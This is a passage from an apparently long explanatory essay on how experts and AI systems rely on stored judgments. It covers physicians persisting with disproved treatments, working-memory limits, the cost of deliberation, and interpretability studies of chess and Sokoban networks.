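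A little evidence from outside chess fits the same pattern. Lewandowsky and Kirsner found in 2000 that experienced bush firefighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on how the researchers presented the problem. One senior expert was not misled. However, Bilalić and colleagues cite James Reason's work on accidents, which describes experienced operators, including some at nuclear power stations, who kept to a practiced routine after a malfunction had made it inappropriate.

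The studies don't support a general rule that experts lose more than novices when conditions change. Experts lost more in bridge, but they recovered. They fell behind novices in the tax study and on puzzles built to mislead them, and a better-controlled study reversed the result with bartenders. Feedback may explain some of these differences. A bridge player who bids by the old rules soon gets bad results and has a reason to rethink. The chess players had no such reason because they had found a checkmate, and an accountant who claims a deduction that no longer exists may not find out until the tax authorities respond.

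## Records of medical practice after a treatment is disproved

Physicians may get even less feedback than those accountants. A patient who recovers after a useless treatment looks just like a patient cured by an effective one, so showing that a treatment doesn't work can take a trial with thousands of patients. Once the results are out, hospital and insurance records show whether physicians stop using the treatment.

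A *medical reversal* occurs when better evidence shows that an established medical practice does not work or does harm. Reversals offer a real-world test of persistence, because physicians adopted the treatment to improve health and the new evidence shows that it doesn't. The rules changed in the bridge experiment, but here the stored judgment was wrong from the start, at least for the patients studied.

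### How researchers count reversals

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it no better than a lesser alternative, 138 (38%) found it better, and the rest were inconclusive.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered 3,017 trials published between 2003 and 2017 and found 396 reversals, which is 13% of all the trials and about 24% of those that tested an established practice. The count excludes 19 apparent reversals that a systematic review contradicted. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 and were inconclusive about 28%, and the rest had no systematic review.

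Neither 24% nor 40% is an estimate of how much of medicine doesn't work. Researchers have more reason to run an expensive trial of a practice they doubt, and journal editors choose which results to publish. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted some practices as established even though they weren't widely used. Many reversals apply only to certain patients. For example, the antidepressant sertraline did no better than a placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease, which doesn't mean it fails in everyone else.

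### Blood sugar in intensive care

In 2001, a trial found that critically ill patients were more likely to survive if they received enough insulin to keep their blood sugar close to normal. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, an American surgical program then made strict blood sugar control a measure of hospital quality, and professional associations recommended it for critically ill patients in 2007 and 2008. But in 2009, NICE-SUGAR, a trial of about 6,000 patients, found that strict control increased deaths. *The Emperor Has No Clothes?*, a review of research on sepsis, reports death rates of 27.5% with strict control and 24.9% without.

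*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined the records of 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units. Before the 2001 trial, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the strict range on their first day. After the trial, this share grew by 1.7% of its value every three months. At that rate it would have reached roughly a quarter of patients by 2009, and it didn't fall after NICE-SUGAR.

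However, there was an immediate 22% drop in the proportion of patients whose blood sugar was too low. Many physicians had apparently heard about the trial and took more care to avoid insulin's most obvious danger, without giving up strict control. The records show patients' blood sugar but not their physicians' targets, and some patients are in the strict range without any insulin. Still, if most physicians had abandoned strict control, the share of patients in that range, which had risen since 2001, should have started to fall.

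Slow updates to guidelines are not a good explanation here, since *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* notes that the professional associations changed their recommended target in 2009, the same year as NICE-SUGAR. The quality measure may matter more. Normal blood sugar is only a means to survival, but a hospital that scores its staff on it has made it a goal in itself. A judgment written into a hospital's rules could stay in force after its justification is gone, even if individual physicians had changed their minds.

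*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* found that none of the 49 intensive care units studied had used intensive insulin treatment even before NICE-SUGAR, so physicians there had less to change after the trial.

### Opening a blocked artery days after a heart attack

A heart attack usually begins when an artery supplying the heart becomes blocked. Opening it quickly can save heart muscle. Many cardiologists also believed that opening it days later would help in the long run, an idea that *Acute ischemic heart disease and interventional cardiology* calls the open-artery hypothesis.

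The Occluded Artery Trial tested this in 2006 with 2,166 stable patients who had had heart attacks 3 to 28 days earlier. Opening the artery and inserting a stent, a small mesh tube that holds it open, did not reduce deaths, further heart attacks or severe heart failure over four years. The American guidelines changed about a year later.

Marc Deyell and colleagues used a national registry to study how cardiologists treated 28,780 such patients. *Impact of Revascularization Clinical Guideline Recommendations on US Clinical Practice* (Gurm, 2011) reports how often the cardiologists opened the blocked artery.

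| | Before the trial | After the trial | After the guidelines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 54.2% | 52.8% | 51.9% |
| Hospitals with fuller records | 42.4% | 39.9% | 38.5% |

Even these small declines disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. MDedge's *No Benefits, Definite Risks* also reports that the rate didn't fall in any subgroup, whatever the type of hospital or insurance.

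Some of these cardiologists may have had good reasons for doing the procedure. About 90% of the registry patients had a different type of heart attack from most patients in the trial, and some had the procedure after only one day. The registry also didn't record who still had chest pain, a symptom that could justify the procedure. Gurm, himself a cardiologist, thinks that most of the patients could have managed with drugs alone, but the data can't show how many.

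### Treatments that physicians dropped quickly

In vertebroplasty, a physician injects bone cement into a collapsed vertebra to relieve pain. American use of this and a closely related procedure rose by 741% between 2001 and 2008, according to *Unwarranted regional variation in vertebroplasty and kyphoplasty in Switzerland*. In two trials published in 2009, vertebroplasty relieved pain no better than a sham procedure without cement. The physicians in one trial tapped gently during the sham to imitate the real procedure, according to *Analysis of the most influential publications on vertebral augmentation*.

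*Results of Vertebral Augmentation Treatment* reports that referrals at the Mayo Clinic fell by nearly half after the trials, even though the trials had only 78 and 131 patients. In *Were VCF patients at higher risk of mortality*, Ong, Beall and colleagues (2017) found a steep decline across the American Medicare program over the next five years. They consider the decline a mistake because patients who had the procedures were less likely to die. But physicians may choose healthier patients for the procedures, so the comparison doesn't show that the procedures save lives.

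Swedish cardiologists changed their practice even faster. Drug-eluting stents slowly release a drug that helps keep the artery from narrowing again, and by 2006 they made up about 60% of the stents used in Sweden. Reports then emerged that year that they could cause life-threatening complications. *Do responses to news matter?* (Avdic, von Hinke and colleagues, 2024) reports that their share was below 10% a year later. Swedish hospital physicians receive salaries, and they could switch to the older bare-metal stents, which they insert in the same way. But later studies found that the newer stents were better for some patients, and their use rose again, so the rapid switch was partly an overreaction.

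Danger may explain some, but not all, of the difference in speed. In *Patient and provider-level factors associated with changes in utilization of treatments* (2020), Smith, Desai and colleagues tracked the use of two drugs among Medicare patients. A trial had found that fenofibrate didn't help people with diabetes who were already taking statins. Its use among these patients fell from 6.9% by only 0.01 percentage points per quarter. At that rate, it would take well over a century to disappear. Dronedarone had proved unsafe for people with a lasting heart rhythm disorder, and its use among them fell from 3.8% by 0.13 points per quarter, fast enough to disappear in about seven years. Other treatments don't fit this pattern. Strict glucose control persisted although it increased deaths, and vertebroplasty declined after trials that had found only a lack of benefit.

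### Reasons for carrying on

The treatments that persisted had a plausible mechanism, such as opening a blocked artery or lowering high blood sugar to normal. Physicians who believe in the mechanism may find it easier to doubt a trial that contradicts it. They also remember patients who did well. When a trial called ORBITA cast doubt on some uses of stents, cardiologists responded with letters from grateful patients, according to the Lown Institute's *Can one study change clinical practice?* Such letters can't show how the patients would have felt without a stent.

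The evidence about payment is better. In *Selective Hearing* (2016), Howard, David and Hockenberry examined a common knee operation in Florida before and after a trial found that it didn't help people with osteoarthritis. Surgeons performed fewer operations afterward, but the decline was smaller at physician-owned surgery centers. Owners earn more from each operation, but they may also have believed in surgery more strongly to begin with, so money may not explain the whole difference.

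Gurm says that patients and physicians often prefer to do something beyond prescribing drugs. Fear of lawsuits could have the same effect, since a physician may expect more blame for withholding a treatment than for giving a useless one. Both explanations are plausible, but the records of glucose control and late artery opening don't test them.

Habit is the explanation closest to caching, but evidence from cardiologists who moved to another region counts against a simple version of it. A 2018 study by Molitor, cited by Avdic and colleagues, found that they largely changed their treatment to match local practice. If they had been acting on fixed personal habits, they would have kept treating patients as they had before. Colleagues, equipment and hospital rules may do more to keep a disproved treatment in use than anything an individual physician has stored.

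### Do more expert physicians hold on longer?

To test whether more expert physicians persist more with disproved treatments, researchers have to compare physicians who differ in experience or specialty. *De-adoption and exnovation in the use of carotid revascularization* (Bekelis, Skinner and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison among 9,158 American physicians who performed procedures to clear or widen narrowed neck arteries, which can cause strokes. These procedures declined by 37.7% between 2006–07 and 2012–13.

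Physicians with more than 25 years of experience cut back more than those with fewer than 12. The extra reduction was 23% in the paper's abstract but 16% in its results section. The researchers adjusted for changes in each physician's total number of operations, so approaching retirement probably doesn't explain it. If experience made physicians steadily more entrenched, we would expect the opposite. The result is more surprising because older physicians tend to do worse on tests of current knowledge.

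Specialty had the opposite effect. Vascular surgeons, for whom these procedures were a large part of their work, reduced them by only 32%, compared with 73% for interventional radiologists and 78% for cardiologists. Income could explain the difference, as could greater confidence in a familiar procedure or a different mix of patients. Some of the remaining operations were also probably appropriate, because guidelines had raised concerns mainly about patients without symptoms and those over 80.

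A study of drug-eluting stents in Pennsylvania at first seems to show that experience makes physicians more likely to persist with a treatment after evidence against it. *Maintaining Beliefs in the Face of Negative News* (Staats, Kc and Gino, 2018) analyzed about 147,000 procedures by cardiologists before and after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2006 that doctors use fewer of these stents. It concluded that experienced cardiologists discounted the bad news more rapidly as time passed.

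The figures in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Resisting change in the face of negative news?* are less clear-cut. Before the warning, cardiologists were 6.3% more likely to use the newer stents for each standard deviation of extra experience. Afterward they were 2.8% more likely, a gap less than half as large. Later evidence partly restored the stents' reputation, so some cardiologists who discounted the warning may have been right.

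Staats and colleagues added two laboratory experiments, in which people who felt more expert stuck with a failing investment. These experiments deserve little weight. Gino ran both, and other researchers have accused her of falsifying data in different studies, which she denies. Her co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in her papers, that they never had the raw data from either experiment. Staats says Gino had no part in collecting or analyzing the data on cardiologists.

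Specialists sometimes respond faster than generalists. Smith and colleagues found that cardiologists gave up dronedarone more quickly than primary care physicians did. *Uptake of evidence by physicians* (Vu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined the use of anemia drugs in people with kidney disease after a 2009 trial linked one of the drugs, darbepoetin, to strokes. It concluded that kidney specialists were largely more responsive than primary care physicians, but the results varied between drugs and types of insurance. In traditional Medicare, the specialists' use of darbepoetin rose relative to that of primary care physicians just after the trial. Differences by age were also inconsistent.

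Specialists cutting back on a procedure central to their own work were the slowest to change, and in their case the effects of money and expertise are hardest to separate. So these studies don't show that more expertise generally makes doctors persist longer with a disproved treatment.

### The same bill for different reasons

Insurance claims don't show why a physician ordered a disproved treatment. The physician may not have heard of the trial, may have read it and doubted that it applied to the patient, may have been following the hospital's routine, or may have known the treatment was useless but given it because the patient insisted. Only the physician following routine looks much like someone using a cached instrumental value, and even then the judgment may be the hospital's.

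Average rates can also hide changes in both directions. Avdic and colleagues describe a study by Everhart and colleagues of a drug combination for people with diabetes. After evidence showed that the combination didn't work, physicians prescribed it less on average, but many prescribed it more.

A cardiologist who expects an open artery to make the patient live longer is mistaken about a means. One who agrees that the patient will live no longer and feel no better, but still wants the artery open, has come to treat the means as an end. Insurance records can't distinguish the two, so researchers could learn more by asking physicians, before they choose a treatment, what they expect it to achieve.

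### What has made physicians stop sooner

A regulator's warning can change practice when a trial has not. Vu and colleagues found no immediate drop in darbepoetin use after the 2009 trial, but when the FDA strengthened its warning in 2011, use dropped at once by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points in all three insurance groups. That is a substantial change for a drug that only 3 to 5% of these patients were taking. But Avdic and colleagues cite a review of 20 years of FDA safety communications, which found that many had a delayed effect or none.

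Guidelines have a mixed record. In Sweden, the 2007 guidelines on stents reduced the differences between cardiologists, and patients did better afterward. The American guidelines against late artery opening had little or no effect. *De-adopting Low-Value Care* (2020) argues that evidence is essential but not sufficient, and that respected colleagues and the way physicians are paid also influence practice. Vertebroplasty fits this argument fairly well. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons advised against it, and Australia withdrew public funding for it in 2011.

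Most of this evidence compares practice before and after a change, so other events at the time may have contributed. Doctors probably also give up a treatment more readily when they have an alternative. A Swedish cardiologist who gave up drug-eluting stents could still use bare-metal stents, but a cardiologist who leaves an artery blocked has to persuade the patient, and perhaps colleagues, that drugs are enough.

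## Working-memory limits and the cost of thinking as causes of caching

Money and hospital rules can help keep a disproved treatment in use, but they don't explain why people store judgments in the first place. People may do it because they can keep only a few things in mind at once and so can't work everything out afresh. They may also do it because thinking takes time and effort, however much they can remember. The distinction between these causes matters for AI because a program that can consult hundreds of thousands of words at once may have no shortage of memory, but every computation still takes time and electricity.

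### How many things fit in mind

*Working memory* is the ability to hold information briefly and use it. A common test is to read out a list and ask people to repeat it. For many kinds of list they manage about seven items, as Miller (1956) reported in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. The limit seems to apply to the number of chunks (here, digits or words) and hardly at all to how much information each chunk contains. A word picked from a list of 1,000 carries about three times as much information as a digit, so if working memory held a fixed amount of information, someone who can repeat seven digits would manage only two or three words. People manage about five.

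People can get around the working-memory limit by making each chunk larger. Most people can repeat only about nine binary digits (zeros and ones). Miller describes how Sidney Smith trained himself to rename every group of three, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. Smith could remember 12 of the new digits, which gave him 36 binary digits, and with larger groups he reached about 40. Volunteers who studied such a scheme for five or ten minutes improved less than expected. Miller concluded that the translation has to be almost automatic, because someone still translating one group will miss part of the next. Chunking therefore relieves working memory fully only after a person has also cached the translation.

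In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) argues that the underlying limit is only three to five chunks, and that people reach seven by grouping or rehearsing items. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are 12 items to someone who sees only letters, but four to someone who recognizes the FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. To measure the underlying limit, experimenters have to prevent grouping and rehearsal, for instance by making people repeat a word aloud throughout. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people who couldn't rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs.

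Psychologists disagree about exactly how many items working memory can hold. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives spans of about eight for digits, six for words, four to five for colors and less than two for shaded cubes. Some psychologists think the limit depends on time rather than the number of items. But all of these estimates are small compared with what planning can require. A chess player who considers three moves and three replies to each has nine positions to compare.

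One way to cope with limited working memory is to plan in larger steps. Someone planning a trip thinks "take the train to the airport" and ignores every turn on the way to the station. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* describes simulated planners that tended to lose their place in long sequences of actions. Larger steps could let them reach goals they would otherwise fail to reach. Limited memory is therefore a reason to store sequences of actions, but the stored sequences can support planning as well as replace it.

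### How experts hold more

Practice increases how much experts can hold in memory in their own field, so if limited working memory were the main reason for caching, experts should need caching less. With about 250 hours of practice, one person raised the number of digits he could repeat from 7 to 80. People who do this give the digits a meaning, for example by treating 4, 6, 4 as the start of a running time of 46 minutes and 40-odd seconds. They also link the groups of digits to a fixed set of cues, which they go through again to recall the digits.

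In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended this explanation to skilled work in general. According to their theory of *long-term working memory*, which Delaney (2018) reviews in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, experts learn to put new information into long-term memory quickly, along with cues for retrieving it. Long-term memory can then do part of the job of working memory, so an expert can keep track of more while planning. But the stored information has to suit the task. After 50 hours of practice, a woman who had never played chess could memorize positions, but what she stored helped her only to put the pieces back, not to play.

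Long-term working memory theory would explain why chess players still remember a position well after doing another task. Most interruptions don't harm their reasoning either, and long, demanding ones harm it only a little. Template theory may also explain this, since under that theory players also store positions quickly in long-term memory. Delaney notes that the two theories are hard to compare because long-term working memory is a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes vague.

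On either theory, experts can hold more in mind than novices can. Strong chess players seem to use this to search further ahead in complex positions. But they have also stored far more patterns than weaker players, so a shortage of working memory probably isn't the only reason people cache.

### The cost of thinking with ample memory

Shannon's chess machine could not have followed every line of play even with a perfect memory, because the calculation would have taken far too long. Long searches are also prone to error.

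Daw and colleagues used this second cost to explain when animals plan and when they rely on habit. In their model, one system searches ahead and another looks up cached values. Each system estimates how good an action is and how uncertain that estimate is. The animal then uses the less uncertain estimate:

use the planned value if Var(planned) < Var(cached); otherwise use the cached value

Var stands for variance, a measure of how far the true value might lie from the estimate.

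Early in training, planning works better because it makes better use of limited experience. When a rat finds food, the planning system can immediately revise the value of every action that leads there, while the caching system revises those values one step at a time, working back from the food over many trials. The cached values eventually catch up, and search errors then favor caching, since Daw and colleagues assume that each step of search adds some error and that looking up a value adds none.

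A rat that must press a lever and then go to a food tray has to search two steps ahead to evaluate the press, but only one to evaluate going to the tray. In the simulations, cached values came to control the lever press after long training, while planning still controlled the visit to the tray. Real rats show the same difference, although few experiments have tested it. Planning also continued to control the lever press when two actions led to two different foods, because the rat then had less experience with each action, which left the cached values more uncertain.

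The model can also explain why an outdated value persists. The uncertainty of a cached value depends on how much experience lies behind it and how often the animal expects the world to change. If an experimenter makes the food unpleasant, the cached value of pressing the lever becomes wrong but no more uncertain, so it stays in control. (Most attempts to produce this effect of long training in people have failed, so the model may describe rats better than it describes us.)

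An agent can also combine the two methods by searching part of the way and then using cached values, as Shannon's program did. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* presents a model that searches the options where more thought is most likely to improve the choice, and uses cached values for the rest. This is close to *resource-rational* planning, in which an agent keeps thinking only while the expected improvement in its choice justifies the extra time and effort. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide*, similarly treat many problems of self-control as decisions about whether to accept an easy default or put in the effort to choose more carefully.

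An agent can also reuse whole plans. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* describes a simulated agent that begins to plan but stops if it expects to reach a situation for which one stored plan has a probability above 0.9. It then adopts that plan without evaluating it again. This saves computation, but the agent calculated that probability earlier, and the plan may have become a bad one since. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* argues that models based on reusing earlier computation explain extreme habits better than they explain how people override them.

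### A delivery driver and a toll bridge

Suppose a delivery driver has learned that a toll bridge is worth paying for because it saves time. That judgment is a cached instrumental value. Today there is a 5% chance that roadworks have made the bridge the slower route, in which case the driver would lose 40 minutes by taking it. (The figures are invented.) Trusting the stored judgment therefore loses the driver an average of 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes.

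Checking the traffic and choosing a route takes 3 minutes. The driver still makes a mistake 1% of the time and loses the same 40 minutes, so the average time lost with planning is 3 + 0.01 × 40 = 3.4 minutes. The driver does better to trust the stored judgment.

In general, let *p* be the chance that the judgment is out of date, *L* the loss from a wrong choice, *c* the cost of planning and *e* the chance that planning gives the wrong answer. Planning is worthwhile when

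*p* × *L* > *c* + *e* × *L*

The table changes the driver's figures and gives the average cost of each method in minutes.

| Situation | Trusting the judgment | Planning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2.0 | 3.4 | Trust |
| Planning takes 1 minute | 2.0 | 1.4 | Plan |
| Chance of roadworks is 20% | 8.0 | 3.4 | Plan |
| A wrong choice costs 200 minutes | 10.0 | 5.0 | Plan |
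| Judgment is out of date only 1% of the time | 0.4 | 3.4 | Trust |
| Out of date 1% of the time, and planning takes 1 minute | 0.4 | 1.4 | Trust |
| Out of date 1% of the time, and planning takes 6 seconds with 0.1% errors | 0.4 | 0.14 | Plan |

Greater ability can favor either caching or planning. An experienced driver may have learned to ignore the usual rule in August, when most roadworks take place, so the rule is rarely wrong when the driver does use it. That favors caching. But a more able driver may also plan faster and with fewer mistakes, which favors planning. The outcome depends on whether the rule or the planning improves more.

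The calculation also assumes that the driver knows how likely roadworks are. If the chance has risen to 20% but the driver still believes it is 5%, the driver will trust the judgment and lose an average of 8 minutes per trip, when planning would have added only 3.4 minutes. Greater ability solves this problem only if it improves the driver's estimate of how often things change. A driver who gets stuck in traffic will soon revise that estimate, but a physician may not revise theirs if their patients recover anyway.

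The costs of thinking don't make the driver value the bridge for its own sake. A driver who sees a sign saying the bridge is closed will take another route. These costs can explain why an agent doesn't check a stored judgment, but not why it would keep the judgment after checking shows it is wrong.

### Which of these limits AI systems share

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many AI agents, can keep far more information available at once than people can. Developers measure a model's *context*, the text it can consult at once, in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a test in which a model must find the right one of eight similar passages. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with contexts of up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% in the same two ranges.

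Finding a passage is easier than reasoning about many, though. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* requires models to draw conclusions from long, fragmented medical records. The best model passed only 43.9% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra passed 41.7%. The test also requires medical judgment, so trouble with long texts may not explain all the failures.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that a model can fail to use information that is still in its context. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the n-back task, in which a model sees a series of letters and says whether each matches the one *N* places earlier. The median sensitivity score, on which guessing earns zero, fell from 2.57 at one place back to 0.52 at six. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because every letter stayed in the context.

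Gong then looked inside the models and found that they had the information they needed, but other letters interfered with its use. When the models missed a match, the parts that contributed most to the answer were usually attending to the right letter. When they reported a false match, they were usually attending to the misleading letter, but Gong could still tell from their internal activity that it was in the wrong place. Blurring the identity of the other letters inside the models improved the score in 42 of 43 comparisons, while sharpening the models' attention hardly helped.

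People also do worse on this task as *N* grows, but that is weak evidence of a shared memory limit. Cowan excludes n-back as a measure of human capacity because people have to keep updating the list as well as remember it. Gong also trained small two-layer networks on the task, and with most ways of encoding position, they did not get worse as *N* grew, so the limit isn't built into this type of network. The 15 models were also small by 2026 standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

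Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) found in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* that interference and disorder could matter more than the amount a model has to remember. Five models of similar size solved 88.3% of math problems normally and 88.5% when they also had to remember a sequence of three words. On analogies, the same extra task lowered their accuracy from 45% to 38.5%. But mixing the steps of several math problems cut accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%, even though the models still had all the information.

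Outdated information causes a similar problem. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters became steadily less accurate at retrieval as interference from earlier information built up. Even models that could describe a good strategy failed to benefit from it. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that a longer context gave no protection. Larger models were better at remembering old information after new information arrived, but size made little difference to how well they remembered new information that followed a lot of old information. This can look like reliance on a stale cached value, but the model is failing to use current information in its context, not avoiding the computation that planning requires.

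The cost of thinking applies to AI more clearly than working-memory limits do. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it usually has to write more tokens to think for longer. OpenAI charges $50 per million tokens that GPT-6 Astra writes, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost 50 cents. That is trivial for one important decision, but the same amount of reasoning for each of 100,000 routine decisions would cost $50,000. OpenAI also charges double for a mode that runs up to twice as fast.

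OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have cached more of the answers, or it may plan more within each step. We can't tell which from the length of its written reasoning.

Developers can run several copies of an AI system to examine different options at the same time, so planning takes less time, though no less computation. But they also need to train the system only once for all the copies, so it is worth caching judgments that no single person would have time to learn. A cached value that goes out of date will be out of date in every copy, whereas human experts who trained in different places and decades may at least disagree.

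People and AI systems both use external memory, such as written notes. When a long task filled the context, earlier models summarized their work, and OpenAI says that each summary could leave out details such as why a fix had failed. The model might then keep a conclusion without the reason for it, much as people do with a cached value. When GPT-6 Astra works in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it can keep notes and search its earlier contexts, so it can often recover the reason with little effort. But it may not search for the reason if the stored conclusion still seems right.

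## Experiments on game-playing programs and language models

Many chess programs combine a trained network, which stores judgments, with a separate search program for deliberation. Researchers can remove the search and measure how well the network plays alone. They can't similarly switch off a chess master's ability to calculate to see how well the master plays by recognition alone. They can also look inside the network to see how it selects a move.

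### AlphaZero with and without search

The move probabilities that AlphaZero's network produces are cached actions, and its estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, is a cached value. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the search uses both. It simulates many continuations, preferring moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that it hasn't tried often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search averages that estimate into the score of each move that led there. AlphaZero then plays the move it has explored most.

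The search also trains the network. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty that discourages large weights. Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the network's estimate of it. For each move *a*, π(*a*) is the share of the search that went to that move, and *p*(*a*) is the probability the network gave it. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search finds that it forces checkmate and spends 90% of its effort there. Training raises the 2%, so in a similar position the network may suggest the sacrifice at once.

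Deliberation therefore keeps correcting the cache, and a better cache helps the search select which positions to examine. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, yet it won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the other 72.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured what search adds by entering AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, in a tournament with and without search. The table gives their Elo ratings. The versions with search ran 400 simulations per move.

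| Program | Move probabilities only | Position values only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

AlphaZero with search was 478 points stronger than AlphaZero using only its position values, enough to score about 94% against that version. (The values-only version still looks one move ahead, because it compares the positions its legal moves lead to.) Leela's values without search came close to AlphaZero with search, so a better cache can make up for a good deal of missing deliberation. But search still added 440 points to Leela's values, nearly as much as it added to AlphaZero's. The gain should have been much smaller if a better cache made deliberation unnecessary. Two programs are too few to establish a trend, though, and search added somewhat less to Leela when measured against move probabilities instead of values.

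### A chess network without a search program

Ruoss and colleagues also tested how far amortization can go. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years. They then trained networks to predict the evaluations. A network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

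The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. It can't have memorized most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data.

The network had trouble finishing games it was winning. Whenever Stockfish saw a forced checkmate, the researchers recorded a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the checkmate would take. A network trained on these numbers rates a mate in three and a mate in five equally. It also has no record of its previous moves, so it can switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Its cached values were accurate but didn't show which moves brought checkmate closer. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose when the network gave each of its top five moves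 at least a 99% chance of winning, so even the grandmaster rating depended on a little search.

In a further experiment with smaller networks, one that learned the values of moves solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one that learned only which move Stockfish preferred solved 65.7%. The first network had about 29 times as many training examples, and when the researchers gave both the same amount of data, they concluded that the extra examples were probably the main reason for the gap. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that it is better to store values than actions.

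Stored judgments can also be very specific. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position in which a chess network without search advances a pawn to trap a white rook. Removing one white pawn elsewhere on the board makes the advance fail, and the network no longer chooses it. The network also recognizes a fortress, a position in which one side can hold out for a draw even though a simple piece count would suggest that it loses. These are selected examples, but they show that a program can respond to an exception without a separate search.

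### Planning inside a network

A network without a search program may still plan. It computes in a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before, so it could carry out several steps of reasoning in choosing a move.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such reasoning in the part of Leela that proposes moves. They used puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on another square. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about the rook's destination before it chooses the knight move.

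To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that ruined the solution. They ran the network on both boards, then copied its internal activity for a single square from the changed board into its run on the original. If the network's preference for the right move fell sharply, the activity for that square had held information the choice depended on. In one of the middle layers, copying the activity for the square of the player's following move reduced the odds of the right move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among most of the other squares, even the most influential would have lowered it only to about 37%.

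Jenner and colleagues could also read the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent didn't reply by capturing the piece that had just moved. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

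Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent built without a search program or a model of how the game works. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

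The researchers could tell from the agent's internal activity which way it expected to push a box off each square. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes from both ends and sometimes replaced one that turned out to be blocked. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

In levels with a short and a long path, they then altered the agent's activity so that it represented the long path as its plan. The agent took the long path and solved the level 90 to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% after random alterations of similar size. Changing the planned route of a box was less reliable, but still worked far more often than random changes.

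Training can therefore store a procedure for deliberating as well as the results of deliberation. Removing the search program may then leave some planning in place, which makes it harder to tell how much a program relies on cached results. The same difficulty arises in think-aloud studies of human experts.

### When stored caution overrides a winning move

Leela's network sometimes finds the winning move and then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, discovered this by working out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move was the top choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. The tests Jenner and colleagues had used showed that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles.

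The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers put more weight on keeping the king safe and limiting the opponent's threats. When they altered the network's activity to give these threats less weight, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way.

The mistake was more in the network's stored actions than in its stored values. In 97% of these puzzles, it estimated a better result after the right move than after the move it preferred. But a safe king is only a means to winning, and the preference for safety influenced the choice even though the network had already calculated the win and safety no longer helped achieve it. This is one of the closest parallels in AI to a cached instrumental value that persists after it stops being useful.

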